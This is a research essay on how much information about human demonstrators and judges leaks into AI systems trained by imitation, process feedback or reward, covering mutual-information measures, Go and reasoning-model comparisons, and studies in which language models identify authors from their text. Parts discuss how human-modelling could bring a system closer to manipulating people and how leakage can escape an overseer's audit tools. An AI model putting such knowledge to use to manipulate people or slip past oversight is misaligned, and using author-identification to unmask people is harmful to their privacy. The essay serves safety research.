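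Another participant, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that mutual information needs an underlying distribution. Mutual information is an average over cases that might have occurred, but a finished model is a single object trained on the work of particular people. The quadratics example assumed that A and B were equally likely to have written a trace. If A writes 95 percent of the traces, a single trace gives only 0.04 bits about its author instead of 0.19, although neither person's habits have changed. The evidence per trace stays at 0.77 bits because it depends only on those habits, which is a reason to report both figures.

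Developers can create a distribution by giving the same problems to several groups of demonstrators and training a separate model on each group's work. They could then measure how well someone can match the models to the groups. This is a practical version of Garrabrant's thought experiment about well-intentioned aliens. The experiment is affordable for small models, but hardly for the largest, which companies train very few times.

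Garrabrant himself objected that mutual information is intractable. The opening move in the example takes only two values, but there are far too many possible page-long reasoning traces for anyone to list their probabilities. Hobson proposed computable approximations, and Garrabrant replied that one would need to know more about which approximations.

Later results support Garrabrant's caution. McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from a realistic number of samples unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. With N samples, such a guarantee will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 47 bits for a million samples. An auditor who made no such assumptions could not certify that a set of demonstrations carried several hundred bits about its authors, even if it did.

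Safety requires an upper bound on leakage, and rare events make one hard to establish. If one trace in a thousand contains a remark that identifies its author, an auditor who reads a thousand traces has about a 37 percent chance of finding no such remarks.

A developer can still estimate mutual information, but without guarantees. McAllester and Stratos recommend treating it as the difference between two entropies and estimating each from how well a trained model predicts. For demonstrations, the developer could train one model to predict the traces from the problems alone and another to predict them from the problems and the author's name. If adding the name improves the predictions by three bits per trace, a trace probably carries about three bits of information about its author. The true figure could be higher or lower, because neither model is likely to be perfect.

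Garrabrant wanted a new concept, "logical mutual information", but admitted that "we don't actually know what it means yet". A particular network and a particular human mind are both fixed, so strictly speaking neither has any entropy, yet examining one may still help a reasoner with limited time to predict the other. Logical mutual information would presumably measure that help. Hobson thought conventional mutual information would do, because human psychology depends a good deal on quantum noise and so a system could not simply derive it from physics.

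### Information that a reader can use

The closest existing thing to what Garrabrant asked for is usable information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had defined a year before the conversation. They replace the unlimited reader with a family V of predictors that a real reader could run, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain size. The usable information that X gives about Y is

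$$I_V(X\to Y) = S_V(Y) - S_V(Y\mid X)$$

where S_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V achieves when it guesses Y from X, and S_V(Y) is the lowest it achieves without X. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer. When V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the measure to test datasets, describes a conditional version that sets aside what some other variable already explains. With the task as that variable, it becomes a usable counterpart to leakage.

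Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. But their usable information is close to zero for a reader who cannot break the code.

Usable information answers Hobson's objection fairly well. The marks that light leaves on a computer case no longer count as leakage, because no realistic reader could extract anything from them. Usable information is also much easier to measure. Xu and colleagues prove that if the family of predictors is not too complex, an estimate from samples will probably be close to the true value, with an error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so quadrupling the data halves it. Steiner's objection remains, because usable information is still an average over a distribution.

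*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version of the measure for single cases, which can be negative. In the quadratics example, when A begins with the formula, the reader's probability for A drops from 50 to 22 percent, so that trace gives −1.17 bits about its true author. These scores could help a developer find the most revealing traces in a dataset.

However, processing data can increase its usable information, so the original definition's bound no longer holds. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it greatly increases what an ordinary reader can learn about them. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it explains why neural networks benefit from turning raw data into more convenient features. But it also makes leakage harder to rule out. A demonstrator's impatience might appear only as a pattern across thousands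 of traces, too faint for a simple classifier to detect. Training could gather that pattern into a single feature that the same classifier detects easily. A developer who tested the demonstrations and found nothing usable could still train a model that contains usable information about the demonstrators.

The result also depends on who the developer assumes will try to extract the information. An overseer with modest tools may find no trace of the demonstrators in a model whose later layers make good use of information about them. A more capable successor may extract more from the same demonstrations, as Christiano warned. Ordinary mutual information is too strict for many purposes, but it doesn't change as the systems extracting the information become more capable.

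### Zero leakage and small leakage

*Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) uses mutual information to argue that some safety goals can be defined well enough to hold up under any amount of optimization pressure. Engineers who worry that a secure device leaks secrets by radio might design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An adversary could still recover information with more elaborate statistics, because correlation detects only linear relationships. For instance, if an internal signal is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the device leaks its square, the correlation is zero, but the leak always reveals whether the signal was 0. If the engineers instead achieve zero mutual information, no adversary can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal.

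A commenter replied that engineers can neither reach nor confirm exactly zero mutual information. If anything produces a correlation, the chance that other influences cancel it exactly is zero. Finite samples can also suggest a dependence that doesn't exist. In the commenter's example, two independent fair coins are each tossed three times, and both give heads, heads, tails. The mutual information calculated from those tosses is about 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero.

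Wentworth answered that optimising a stand-in measure fails because the measure generalises poorly, not because it is approximate. If the measure is within a small amount ε of the true goal everywhere, optimising it gives a result at most 2ε worse than the best possible. Failures happen when the measure is accurate in the cases people tested but badly wrong elsewhere. By this argument, nearly zero mutual information is good enough as long as it stays nearly zero wherever it matters.

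The commenter went too far in claiming that finite samples don't allow an approximation either. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a guaranteed range for the true value whenever both variables have a known, finite number of possible values. But for the quadratics example, with two people and two opening moves, the paper's basic formula requires about 265,000 traces to get within 0.1 bits with 95 percent confidence. Far fewer would be enough in practice, but full reasoning traces have so many possible values that such a guarantee is useless for them.

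Leakage from the demonstrations is zero when, given the task, they are statistically independent of who wrote them. The statisticians Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that no test can confirm this in general. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time in every possible leak-free case, it will also detect any given leak at most 5 percent of the time. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) explains that for every real leak there is a leak-free case that the test cannot distinguish from it.

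The proof assumes that the conditioning variable, here the task, varies continuously. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that testing is possible when the variable takes discrete values that recur. This suggests that anyone collecting demonstrations should give every demonstrator the same list of problems, so that an auditor can compare different people's solutions to the same problem.

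A newer result is a little more favourable to Wentworth. In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) considered tests that must limit false alarms only in the long run. No such test can reliably detect every leak, but Sutherland constructed one that will eventually detect any dependence above a threshold the tester chooses. So an auditor with enough data can hope to rule out large leaks, but never small ones entirely.

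Zero mutual information between a leak and a secret protects the secret only from someone who has nothing else to combine with the leak, and a pretrained model has an enormous amount to combine with it. Better measurement would not solve this problem. For example, a device's radio signal and its electricity use might each reveal nothing about a secret key but reveal it completely when combined. The one-time pad, a method of encryption, works the same way, since neither the coded message nor the pad is useful without the other.

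The quadratics example supports Wentworth on whether a small leak can be safe. If an entire collection of traces carries only 0.01 bits about which of two equally likely people wrote it, nobody can guess the author correctly more than about 56 percent of the time by any method, so the leak doesn't have to be exactly zero.

But the limit has to apply to the whole collection, and at that scale the example supports the commenter. Suppose a strict procedure brings A's rate of factoring down to 51 percent and B's up to 49. A single trace now carries about 0.0003 bits about its author, which an auditor might reasonably round to zero, yet 13,000 traces by A would again supply 15 bits of evidence. Lampson made the same observation about noisy covert channels in 1973, noting that with suitable coding, any nonzero effect can get a message through reliably. To keep 10,000 traces below 0.01 bits in total,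 A and B would have to factor at rates within about 0.12 percentage points of each other. People are unlikely to standardise their written reasoning that closely, and the opening move is only one of the habits that a trace records.

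## How much human information comes in with demonstrations, feedback and task design

If people cannot standardise their written reasoning closely enough to keep leakage near zero, developers could ask them to write less of it. People can also teach a system by judging its reasoning, judging only its answers, or choosing the problems it works on. The system learns something about people from all of these methods, but the amounts differ greatly.

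### Judging answers and judging reasoning

Before the 2021 conversation, Shah thought that the task mostly determines how much a system models humans. On this view, a physics system would learn little about people and a marketing system a lot, regardless of the training method. Garrabrant's worry about the human oversight in IDA persuaded Shah that the training method matters too.

Shah restated the worry as an argument that he and Garrabrant both provisionally accepted. Feedback on results can be almost independent of humans. For example, anyone who checks a proposed solution to a differential equation by substituting it back in should reach the same verdict. Process feedback requires someone to judge whether each step was sensible. Judges could do this while revealing little about themselves if there were a correct standard for good reasoning that was independent of humans. Without one,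 their feedback has to contain information about them, and the system will pick it up. Garrabrant thought this argument was stronger than the original point and believed it, though he wasn't sure.

Shah guessed that process feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, and immediately admitted making up the number. For sales or marketing, Shah guessed an increase of about 1 percent. Both guesses could be right even if process feedback adds the same amount of information in each case. If a physics system would otherwise hold 1 unit of human information, multiplying that by ten adds 9 units. Adding 9 units to a marketing system that already held 900 would be a 1 percent increase. Garrabrant agreed that the difference in mutual information might be small, but still thought that process feedback could bring a system closer to manipulation.

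Developers could avoid the problem by telling people to write down only results, or by replacing those people with an automatic check. Shah and Garrabrant agreed that this would defeat most of the purpose of IDA, because people would no longer be overseeing how the system thinks.

The argument depends on whether a standard independent of humans exists, and for some kinds of judgement one does. Lean checks every step of a proof against such a standard, but it cannot check whether a step was a promising thing to try or whether a person could follow the explanation. Those judgements are closer to what Shah wanted from process feedback. Feedback on results also depends on human standards when no automatic check exists, since someone who rates a transit design reveals their own standards even if they never look at the reasoning behind it.

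### Replacing the demonstrators with aliens

Garrabrant's suggestion that IDA should work nearly as well with well-intentioned aliens offers a way to compare these routes. If aliens wrote the reasoning traces, the language, the notation and probably the order of the steps would change. Their feedback on the reasoning process would differ from ours wherever they found different arguments clear or convincing. Their feedback on results would be the same as ours, because x = 5 solves 3x + 5 = 20 no matter who checks it. This comparison doesn't cover the choice of problems, because Garrabrant imagined replacing only the people inside the training process, not those who decide what it should work on.

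Hobson's reply that aliens would not know English is a serious difficulty for any system that takes its questions in English, because learning a language from people also means learning a good deal about what they discuss and take for granted. A physics system might avoid this by receiving its problems as equations. For social problems, Garrabrant suggested a mixed team in which aliens would break up the problems and humans would only answer factual questions about society. Hobson pointed out that real demonstrators are all human, so they would have to break up a social problem while pretending to know nothing about human societies except what was on a sheet of paper they had been handed. Garrabrant had no firm answer. People can follow rules about notation, but it is much harder for them to reason as if they knew nothing about other people.

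Hobson also suggested that some of the human information is included on purpose. If someone asks an IDA system to put two strawberries on a plate, the human demonstrators supply the values too obvious to mention, such as not destroying the world. Garrabrant partly agreed, but thought the demonstrators would supply only the basics and the system's users would supply the rest. So the aliens have to be well-intentioned by roughly human standards, and replacing the human demonstrators with them would still leave that much human information in the system.

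### Go with and without human games

DeepMind has trained systems to play the board game Go both with and without human examples. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It learned to predict the human player's move 57.0 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier system. They then trained a copy of the network by rewarding it for winning games against earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games.

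The full AlphaGo program searched ahead through possible moves, and the network trained to imitate humans was better at suggesting which moves to search than the one trained further on reward. Silver and colleagues thought this was probably because humans consider a variety of promising moves, whereas training on reward favours the single best one. The variety in the demonstrators' choices therefore helped with the task, and a developer who had removed it as leakage, seemingly irrelevant information about people, would have made the program weaker.

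AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that DeepMind avoided relying on human knowledge because it can be too expensive or unreliable to use, and for some problems doesn't exist. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. A lead of 200 points on this scale means winning about 75 percent of games.

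The best comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Master reached an Elo rating of 4,858 and lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also used some handcrafted features that AlphaGo Zero didn't, so the human games may not explain the whole difference. AlphaGo Zero's results still show that human games weren't necessary for superhuman play.

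Silver and colleagues also measured how well the self-taught networks predicted human professionals' moves. A network of the same design as the three-day AlphaGo Zero, but trained to imitate human games, predicted the professional's move in 54.3 percent of positions. The three-day network, trained without human games, did so in 49.0 percent, and the larger one in 51.3 percent. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, so most of what it takes to predict a professional is knowledge of Go. This strongly supports Hobson's view that a useful measure of human modelling has to set aside what the subject matter itself explains.

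The gap of about five percentage points is a rough measure of how much information about humans the human games add. It could understate the effect, because the imitator learned from amateurs and the test used professionals. It also counts only each network's first choice, so it can't be converted into bits. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win professional games (mean squared error of 0.177, against 0.207 for the imitator). Knowing the game well apparently helps more than knowing the players when predicting the winner, but less when predicting moves.

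Removing the demonstrators therefore doesn't stop a system from predicting skilled people when they do the task well. But it should make their mistakes harder to predict, and those mistakes matter most for Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about independent audits. DeepMind didn't test this directly.

AlphaGo Zero also shows that feedback on a process doesn't have to come from people. At every position, it searches ahead and trains its network to match the moves that the search favours, so it gets feedback on each move. This works because Go has exact rules and a definite winner. The feedback covers only whether a move helps to win, and overseers would want to know more than that about a powerful system's reasoning.

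### Bits per training example

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a language model can learn at most about 16 bits from predicting one token (a word or part of a word) early in training. This maximum falls to about 3 bits later, when the model can already guess most of what comes next. In reinforcement learning with a reward at the end for a right answer, the model learns at most 1 bit from the whole attempt, which may run to more than 10,000 tokens. The reward carries the full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10 percent, it carries about 0.47 bits.

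By these figures, imitating a 10,000-token reasoning trace could supply up to 30,000 bits, while a reward for its final answer could supply at most one bit. Process feedback usually falls in between. A judge who marks each of a hundred steps as good or bad supplies at most 100 bits, though written comments could supply many more.

These estimates are upper limits on information of every kind, and none of them separates what a trace reveals about the problem from what it reveals about its author. Oxford AIGI warns that a model may learn much less than the maximum, and that much of what it does learn may be of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. But details like that wording can reveal who wrote the comment.

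Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how much a model has to store when it learns from reward and when it learns by imitation. They trained a language model with about 7 billion adjustable numbers on school-level word problems while allowing only 13 numbers to change. The model started at 76 percent accuracy. Training on reward raised this to 91 percent, while training it to imitate worked solutions raised it to only 83 percent. With 120 numbers, reward training reached 95 percent and imitation reached 84 percent.

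Their explanation is close to Hobson's objection. Nothing in a demonstration marks which features matter, so an imitator has to store "both the useful structure and the irrelevant details". When trained with reward, the model attempts each problem several times. Training reinforces the features that go with success, and the rest tend to cancel out. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't show that the irrelevant details were about whoever wrote the solutions, because Morris and colleagues didn't test what the imitator had learned about those writers. They also note that imitation might behave differently if the solutions came from the model itself.

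*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reward supplies few bits but that all of them concern success at the task. This makes reward better than imitation for a developer trying to keep out human information, but only if the reward comes from an automatic check. When it comes from people, the bits are partly about those people, and a million judgments could easily reveal which errors they tend to miss.

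The same essay explains that reward works so well with so little information because it makes small, precise changes to a model that has already learned an enormous amount from text, and that it could not teach a language from scratch. AlphaGo Zero started with no prior training, so it had to learn everything by playing, which took 4.9 million games in the three-day run alone.

### DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero

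In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, that partly resemble the pair in the Go comparison. It trained R1-Zero with automatic rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero became good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the same base model on thousands of readable examples, some of them edited by people, and later added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly reduced performance, but kept it because people preferred the result. So some of the human information in R1 helps people read its reasoning but doesn't help it solve problems. Removing that information would make the reasoning harder for people to oversee.

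R1-Zero is much weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero that a system can do without human examples, because it started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, much of it written by people. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during its training, which would give it at most about 5.3 million bits from reward. At 3 bits per token, the base model's training text contains about 44 trillion bits, or eight million times as much. R1-Zero mixed human languages because it had already learned them from that text. The comparison shows that developers can leave out demonstrations of reasoning at the last stage, when most of the human information is already in the model.

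Later in 2025, the Absolute Zero project also removed the human-written problems. Its language model generated its own programming tasks, and a computer checked the answers by running the code. But the project again started from models pretrained on human text.

Much of the industry has been moving towards using more human demonstrations. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes "mid-training", an extra stage in which developers train a model on examples of the behaviour they want before rewarding it. Without this stage, the model may succeed so rarely that it learns almost nothing from the reward. The essay suggests that developers are trying either to collect human data on every economically valuable task or to show models enough examples of people exploring that they learn to explore for themselves.

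### What the problems reveal

Even AlphaGo Zero received the rules of Go, a scoring method, and the shape and symmetries of the board. These contain very little information about any player, but people invented the game. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that every task leaks at least a little information about the human motives behind it. A transit system is for human passengers, so specifying a good one requires describing some of their needs. Even an abstract puzzle contains information about whoever designed it.

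School algebra exercises show how task design can carry information about people. Of the 441 equations x² + bx + c = 0 in which b and c are whole numbers from −10 to 10, only 76, or about 17 percent, have whole-number solutions. In a textbook chapter on factoring, nearly all the equations do. A system rewarded only for correct answers to textbook exercises could therefore learn to try whole numbers first, although nobody demonstrated the habit or gave feedback on it. The habit reflects teachers' liking for tidy answers. The formula for leakage conditions on the task, so it leaves out this information. A project that wants a system to know as little as possible about people would have to measure it separately.

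Kumar and Garrabrant also mention 2019 work by Rohin Shah and others on using the state of the world to infer what people want. In one example, a simulated robot has to cross a room to reach a door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Nobody has told the robot to avoid the vase. But a person has been moving around the room for some time, and someone who didn't care about the vase would probably have broken it. Because the vase is intact, the robot infers that it should go around it.

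The robot can infer a person's preferences from a single look at the room, without demonstrations or feedback. But it was given a model of how a person with particular preferences would act, which it used to work backwards from what it saw. A system without any human model would find the same clue much harder to use. The small amount of human information in a set of puzzles is therefore probably harmless at first, but it could become useful to a system that had learned about people elsewhere.

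Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that a system trained in a virtual environment generated by a computer program would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. In the algebra example, picking the coefficients at random would remove the effect of the teachers' preference for tidy answers from the data, but a person would still have chosen the range from −10 to 10.

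## What a demonstration reveals about the person who gave it

Even when a program generates the problems, people still have to solve them, and each solution contains information about the person who wrote it. A real demonstration records many habits, not only the one tracked in the quadratics example. Which habits reach the dataset depends on whether the developer keeps the answer, the order of the steps, the wording or the timing.

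| Information about the demonstrator | Final answer | Order of steps | Wording | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Almost none if the answer is right | Favourite methods | Favourite phrases, notation and references | Personal rhythm |
| Background and period | Units and number formats | Methods taught at a certain time and place | Dialect, spelling and dated terms | Little |
| Skill and habitual errors | Wrong answers | Detours and missed shortcuts | Misused terms | Hesitation before hard steps |
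| Attention and fatigue | More slips late in a session | Skipped checks | Shorter explanations | Pauses and slowing down |
| Beliefs and aims | Only where the question calls for judgement | What the person tries or checks first | Stated reasons | Little |

Many of these entries are reasonable expectations rather than findings. The best evidence is about identity, probably because a guess at a name is easy to score as right or wrong. Any trait that differs between people can help to identify them, so identification tests also give a rough idea of how much other information a demonstration contains.

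The experiments show that someone who looks for this information can extract it from the record, but not that a system trained to imitate the record will do so.

### Chess players and their moves

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, tested whether chess moves alone, without wording or timing, could identify a player. They trained a neural network on 63.7 million games from Lichess, a free chess site. The network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training pushed games by the same player close together and games by different players apart. To identify an unknown player, they averaged the numbers for 100 of that player's games and looked for the closest match among 2,844 candidates, each represented by 100 known games.

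A neural network identified chess players from their games 98 percent of the time, though it had not trained on any games by the 578 players it was identifying. Many players memorise openings, but the network was still right 86 percent of the time without the moves before move 15, whereas random guessing would succeed 0.04 percent of the time. Differences in skill don't explain the result, since the network also identified 92.5 percent of 522 players whose ratings all lay within 100 points of each other.

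Identifying one of 2,844 equally likely players takes about 11.5 bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result linking error rates to mutual information, implies that a method this accurate must get at least 9 of those bits from the 100 games.

But some of that information may be about the task. The players did not all face the same positions, and a player's choice of opening affects the position for much of the game. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that even when they gave the network only later moves, its representation of a player closely matched the player's favourite openings. So if each position counts as a separate task, 9 bits is too high a minimum for leakage. Researchers would have to give everyone the same positions to find out by how much.

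Top players were much harder to identify. The network picked the right one from 2,157 highly ranked players 31 percent of the time. This matters because a STEM AI would presumably learn from experts. Strong players may choose the same good move more often, which would leave less room for personal style. However, the network had trained only on amateurs, and the top players' games tended to be faster, so the study can't show that expertise itself made them harder to identify.

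McIlroy-Young and colleagues also compared their network with an earlier method that is closer to imitation learning. It trains a separate model to predict each player's moves, then checks which model best predicts the unknown player's moves. On 400 players, it was right 55 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the new network. So the separate models picked up personal style, although they weren't trained to recognise anyone. But each was trained on thousands of games known to be by one person, which made picking up that person's style much easier than it would be for a single system trained on everybody's games together.

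### Writers and their text

Written reasoning also includes the demonstrator's wording and any personal facts that slip in. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models to infer eight personal attributes, including age, location, occupation and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one of their examples, a commuter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is common. Across all the attributes, GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6 percent of the time, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023).

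The 84.6 percent figure has no single chance level, because a random guess at someone's sex will often be right and a random guess at their city almost never will. The test was also fairly favourable to the models, because Staab and colleagues took comments from forums where people were likely to reveal such things. They established the right answers by reading the profiles themselves, so the figure measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers about people whose comments had revealed these details. Worked algebra would reveal much less. More relevantly, the models could still infer attributes such as location and age, often from regional phrases, after commercial software had removed obvious personal details.

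In the newest results, models name the writer rather than only inferring attributes. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can identify who wrote a single text without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The organisers never published these reviews or their authors' names, so no model could have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55 percent of the time. Even guessing from the conference's public list of reviewers would be right only about 0.03 percent of the time.

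Technical reviews are probably the most like reasoning traces of all the texts in these experiments, because they record an expert working through an argument and looking for faults. In an analysis of 5,000 reviews, Fable 5.2 tended to be right when its explanation mentioned the reviewer's technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and wrong when its explanation mentioned the review's layout. These explanations may not accurately describe how the model reached its answers, but they suggest that the reviews' content mattered as well as their style.

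Accuracy depended heavily on the model's prior familiarity with the reviewer. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer for 76 percent of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. Two equally distinctive reviews could therefore reveal very different amounts because one reviewer had published more. A demonstrator who has never published anything is fairly safe from being named, but a model may still infer what kind of person they are.

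A more capable reader can also extract more, as Christiano warned. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier. When Fable 5.2 was only slightly familiar with an account, letting it reason longer raised its accuracy from 8 to 38 percent.

Much of what identifies a researcher is their choice of problem. In a small test on 34 new papers, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing each paper's topic and asked it to name two researchers who worked on that topic. It named one of the paper's authors 12 percent of the time. This rose to 53 percent when it saw the title and abstract, and to 76 percent when it saw the full text and had to name an author. Gloire and Mitra (2026) found a similar effect in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, where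 they gave models a title, an abstract and five possible authors from the same field. The best model picked the right author 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. They attribute this to how researchers frame problems, which is the closest any of these studies comes to testing for beliefs and aims.

Gloire and Mitra emphasise that 20 human researchers were right only 11 percent of the time. But that is worse than guessing, which suggests that something about the test steered people towards the wrong names, so chance is the fairer comparison. A developer who sets the problems would remove much of the signal in both studies, because demonstrators could no longer choose what to work on, though they would still choose how to approach it.

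Facts that people mention in passing can also identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents web access and transcripts of interviews in which scientists described using AI in their work. The agents identified 9 of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, although Lermen and colleagues had to check the matches by hand and were not certain of them. Developers could prevent this leakage more easily than other kinds by deleting remarks that don't help to solve the problem.

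### Pauses and detours in robot demonstrations

Identity tests can't detect a habit that all the demonstrators share. A study of people teaching a robot is more informative about such habits. *Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings of 40 passers-by in a university building who used a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar and pour a topping onto ice cream. Each person gave one demonstration after up to three minutes of practice. Two robotics experts replayed the recordings and marked four kinds of "sidetrack": exploring the controls, making a mistake, moving back and forth to line up with a target, and pausing for at least a second. A third expert checked their work.

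Sidetracks took up about 48 percent of the recorded time, and the average person had more than 14 of them, even though 33 of the 40 people completed the task. A system that copied these recordings faithfully would spend almost half its time repeating beginners' difficulties.

Fang and colleagues also argue that sidetracks cluster where one part of the task gives way to the next. In demonstrations that lasted 84 seconds on average, they found 52 percent of explorations, 59 percent of mistakes and 38 percent of pauses within four seconds of such a change. They don't say how many would fall there by chance, and they describe the window both as four seconds in total and as four seconds in each direction. The task had seven parts and so six changes. The shorter windows would cover at most 29 percent of the time, which would put all three figures above chance. The longer windows could cover 57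 percent, and the clustering would almost disappear.

The evidence about location is a little better. Of the back-and-forth movements, 73 percent began and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the cup, though this isn't surprising for movements meant to line up with a target. The clearest shared habit was using only one control at a time. People did this in 75 percent of the moments when the arm was moving, although combining several controls would have been more efficient.

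Habits like these are a problem for Garrabrant's proposal because a system will probably copy a hesitation or detour that its demonstrators reliably make at the same point. Trained mathematicians should have fewer such habits than people who have just picked up a controller, but they learn many of the same shortcuts and leave out many of the same steps.

The pauses are the only direct evidence about timing in any of these experiments. They might reflect confusion, care or slow reactions. Fang and colleagues didn't try to distinguish these, and they couldn't measure fatigue because nobody worked long enough to get tired. A log of keystrokes, like the one Meta collected from its employees, would keep every pause, but a developer can avoid the problem by saving only the finished text of a solution.

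### Writers who disguise their style

Demonstrators might also try to hide information about themselves. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012), in *Adversarial Stylometry*, tested whether ordinary people can hide their writing style. They recruited 45 people online, collected at least 6,500 words of each person's earlier writing, and used it to train programs that recognise authors from features such as common words and punctuation. Each person then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, and another passage imitating the novelist Cormac McCarthy. The task took about an hour, and participants received no training.

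The disguises seemed to work extremely well, reducing recognition accuracy from over 95 percent to chance, according to Brennan and colleagues. One recognition method attributed 67 percent of the imitations to McCarthy himself. But *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019), a survey, notes that the strongest program stayed above chance.

However, the experiment had no control group. Brennan and colleagues measured the original accuracy on people's earlier writing, where one person's documents often share a subject, and then tested the programs on essays about something else, so the new subject could have caused some of the drop. Wang, Juola and Riddell repeated the study with new writers in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2026), and asked some of them to describe their neighbourhood without disguising their style. The main program had to choose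 among ten possible authors, so chance was 10 percent. It was right 37 percent of the time for the undisguised essays, 22 percent for imitations of McCarthy and 14 percent when people tried to hide their style in their own way.

The disguises worked, but less well than the original study reported. Each group had only 17 to 27 writers, and the original study found imitation more effective than free disguise, so it is uncertain which of the two works better.

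Disguising one's writing style can leave a trace. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) describes later research in which programs could detect the disguise, partly because people hiding their style tend to use shorter sentences and simpler words. An overseer may not mind this, since knowing that a demonstrator disguised their style reveals little about how to manipulate anyone. But the disguise would add a new regularity to the data, which an imitator might copy.

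Wang and colleagues mostly used older kinds of program, which rely on style. Today's language models also use content, which a disguise may not change. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. For one set of private reviews, this cut the accuracy of two models from about 41 to 15 percent. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35 to 31 percent, presumably because the work described in a paper is such strong evidence of who did it. People who disguise their own writing might do better or worse than Gemini, but they would have to maintain the disguise over thousands of solutions while also doing difficult mathematics.

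### What a strict procedure leaves free

Garrabrant wanted demonstrators to follow a reliable algorithm, which could standardize their notation, their layout and much of the order of their steps. This should make them harder to identify than if they tried to disguise their style, because they wouldn't have to invent a new one and remember to keep using it.

When designers fix only the subject of a demonstration, the text still carries information about who wrote it, as the undisguised essays in Wang and colleagues' study show. Everyone answered the same question, yet the program identified the writer correctly almost four times as often as chance. By Fano's inequality, each essay carried at least 0.36 bits about which of the ten people wrote it, and a demonstrator would produce far more text than a single essay.

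Chess players were identifiable from the moves they chose, even though the rules fix almost everything else. Every player has the same goal and the same legal moves in a given position, and every game is recorded in the same notation. The positions players reached may account for part of the result.

A procedure for IDA would have to leave similar choices open. It could include instructions for breaking a hard question into smaller ones and writing them down, but it couldn't specify which smaller questions to ask in every case. If it could, the designers could replace the people with a program, as Christiano and colleagues did in their toy experiments. Garrabrant hoped to copy a skill that nobody can write down as code. That skill would have to show in the choices the procedure leaves open, and those choices would also carry most of the remaining information about the demonstrators.

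A demonstration might still reveal little about the person who gave it if Garrabrant's core of good decision-making exists, because skilled demonstrators would then tend to make the same choices, as top chess players perhaps do. None of these studies tested this, but researchers could do so by training several people in the procedure, giving them identical problems, and checking whether a strong language model can tell their solutions apart.

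Even if the model couldn't tell the demonstrators apart, they might all overlook the same kind of error or stop checking at the same point. To find these shared habits, researchers would need to compare the demonstrators with a system that had learned the task without human demonstrations, as DeepMind could do in Go with AlphaGo Zero.

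## How a learner comes to represent its demonstrators

Imitation training rewards a system only for predicting a demonstrator's next step. But when demonstrators differ in what they would do next, information about the person improves the prediction, so ordinary training indirectly rewards the system for learning about its demonstrators.

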